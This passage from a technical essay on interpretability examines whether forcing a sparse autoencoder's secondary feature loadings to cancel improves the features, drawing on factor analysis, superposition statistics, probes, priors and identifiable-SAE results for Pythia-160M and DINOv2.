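As with the personality questionnaire, a researcher who can choose the axes can make any group of features look balanced by running an axis through the middle of the group. If six tiger features all have a loading of +0.15 on cars, tilting the tiger axis 14 degrees towards cars removes the imbalance. Passing the balance test would therefore not be evidence about the network if the axes were drawn through the dictionary's own features.

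The axes must therefore come from somewhere else. The activations may not provide them, since reconstruction alone can't reliably separate concepts that always occur together, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also notes. Labels help, but they can also mix concepts that often occur together. If texts about tigers often mention jungles, the difference in average activations between tiger texts and other texts includes some "jungle", and so would features balanced around that direction. A first test should therefore use artificial activations, whose concept directions are known.

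### Co-occurrence does not balance

In a dictionary with too few features, a feature's best secondary loading on a missing concept depends on how often that concept occurs with the feature's main concept. Suppose two tiger features fire equally often and each has a best loading of 0.3 on "jungle". Any other loading n adds (n − 0.3)² to the average squared error when the feature fires.

| Loadings on "jungle" | Average added error |
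|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0 |
| 0 and 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.15 and −0.15 | 0.11 |

The balanced pair is worse than having no secondary loadings. This is true whenever the features in a group have the same best loading, because the balance rule forces the loadings to average zero, and any spread around zero adds error.

Balanced loadings can help if the two features differ. Suppose one responds to tigers in the wild and has a best loading of 0.5 on "jungle", while the other responds to tigers in zoos and has a best loading of 0.1. Setting both loadings to zero adds an average squared error of 0.13, while setting them to 0.2 and −0.2 adds 0.09. The balanced loadings capture how the features differ but miss the 0.3 that they share. In factor analysis, a correlation between the factors could account for that shared part. A dictionary with fixed concept directions has no such correlation to adjust, so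 the balance rule leaves the shared part out.

### Where balance could still help

The best argument for expecting balance comes from superposition. If a network placed its concept directions at random in a space of 768 dimensions, the cosines between them would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.036, and about half would be negative. Six features of one group would then have an average loading of only about 0.015 on an unrelated concept. This scatter resembles the random associations that Beauducel expects among questionnaire items, and it produces approximate balance without any constraint. But trained networks need not place their directions at random, and the weekdays show that some large overlaps are meaningful.

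Balanced secondary loadings would be useful to someone who reads a whole group of features at once. A monitor for tigers could add up the encoder's readings for all six tiger features before ReLU or TopK removes any. Every feature would then contribute, as every item does in a questionnaire score, and opposite loadings on cars would cancel. But a weighted sum of linear readings is itself a linear reading, so a single pure tiger direction would work just as well. The group helps mainly when there are too few labels to find that direction.

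A probe that uses many features doesn't need the balance rule, because it can learn its own corrections. If every tiger feature contains a little "car", the probe can give a small negative weight to a car feature. This works only if the dictionary has a car feature and both features are active on the right inputs. Nelson and colleagues trained probes on the features of four SAE designs for Pythia-160M. Accuracy was nearly the same for all four, from 0.906 to 0.909, although the designs differed considerably in reconstruction error and stability. Small impurities may therefore be less of a problem for a probe than for a person who reads one feature at a time.

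Small-variance priors are a softer alternative that keeps secondary loadings small without requiring them to cancel. With a variance of 0.01, such a prior penalizes a secondary loading n by 50n², which is 2 for a loading of 0.2 but only 0.02 for a loading of 0.02. Beauducel objects that these priors do not solve the problem of secondary loadings that are truly large.

Nelson and colleagues tested a similar approach, the identifiable SAE, which penalizes the squared cosines between features that are likely to fire together. The penalty requires no list of concepts, and like the prior it shrinks overlaps of either sign without forcing them to zero. The table shows the results of adding it to AbsTopK. The last row is the share of active features that two training runs had in common, out of all those active in either run.

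| Measure | Pythia-160M, without | Pythia-160M, with | DINOv2, without | DINOv2, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between features | 0.183 | 0.114 | 0.159 | 0.130 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.177 | 0.179 | 0.235 | 0.237 |
| Active features in common | 0.631 | 0.526 | 0.524 | 0.585 |

Overlaps fell by 38 per cent in the language model and 18 per cent in the image model, with almost no increase in error. Reproducibility improved on images but worsened on text, as measured by how closely the two runs matched in which features were active. These results therefore don't show that mild pressure towards smaller overlaps makes the features more trustworthy. The penalty also acts on overlaps between features, so it doesn't distinguish a meaningful overlap, such as the one between Monday and Tuesday, from an accidental one.
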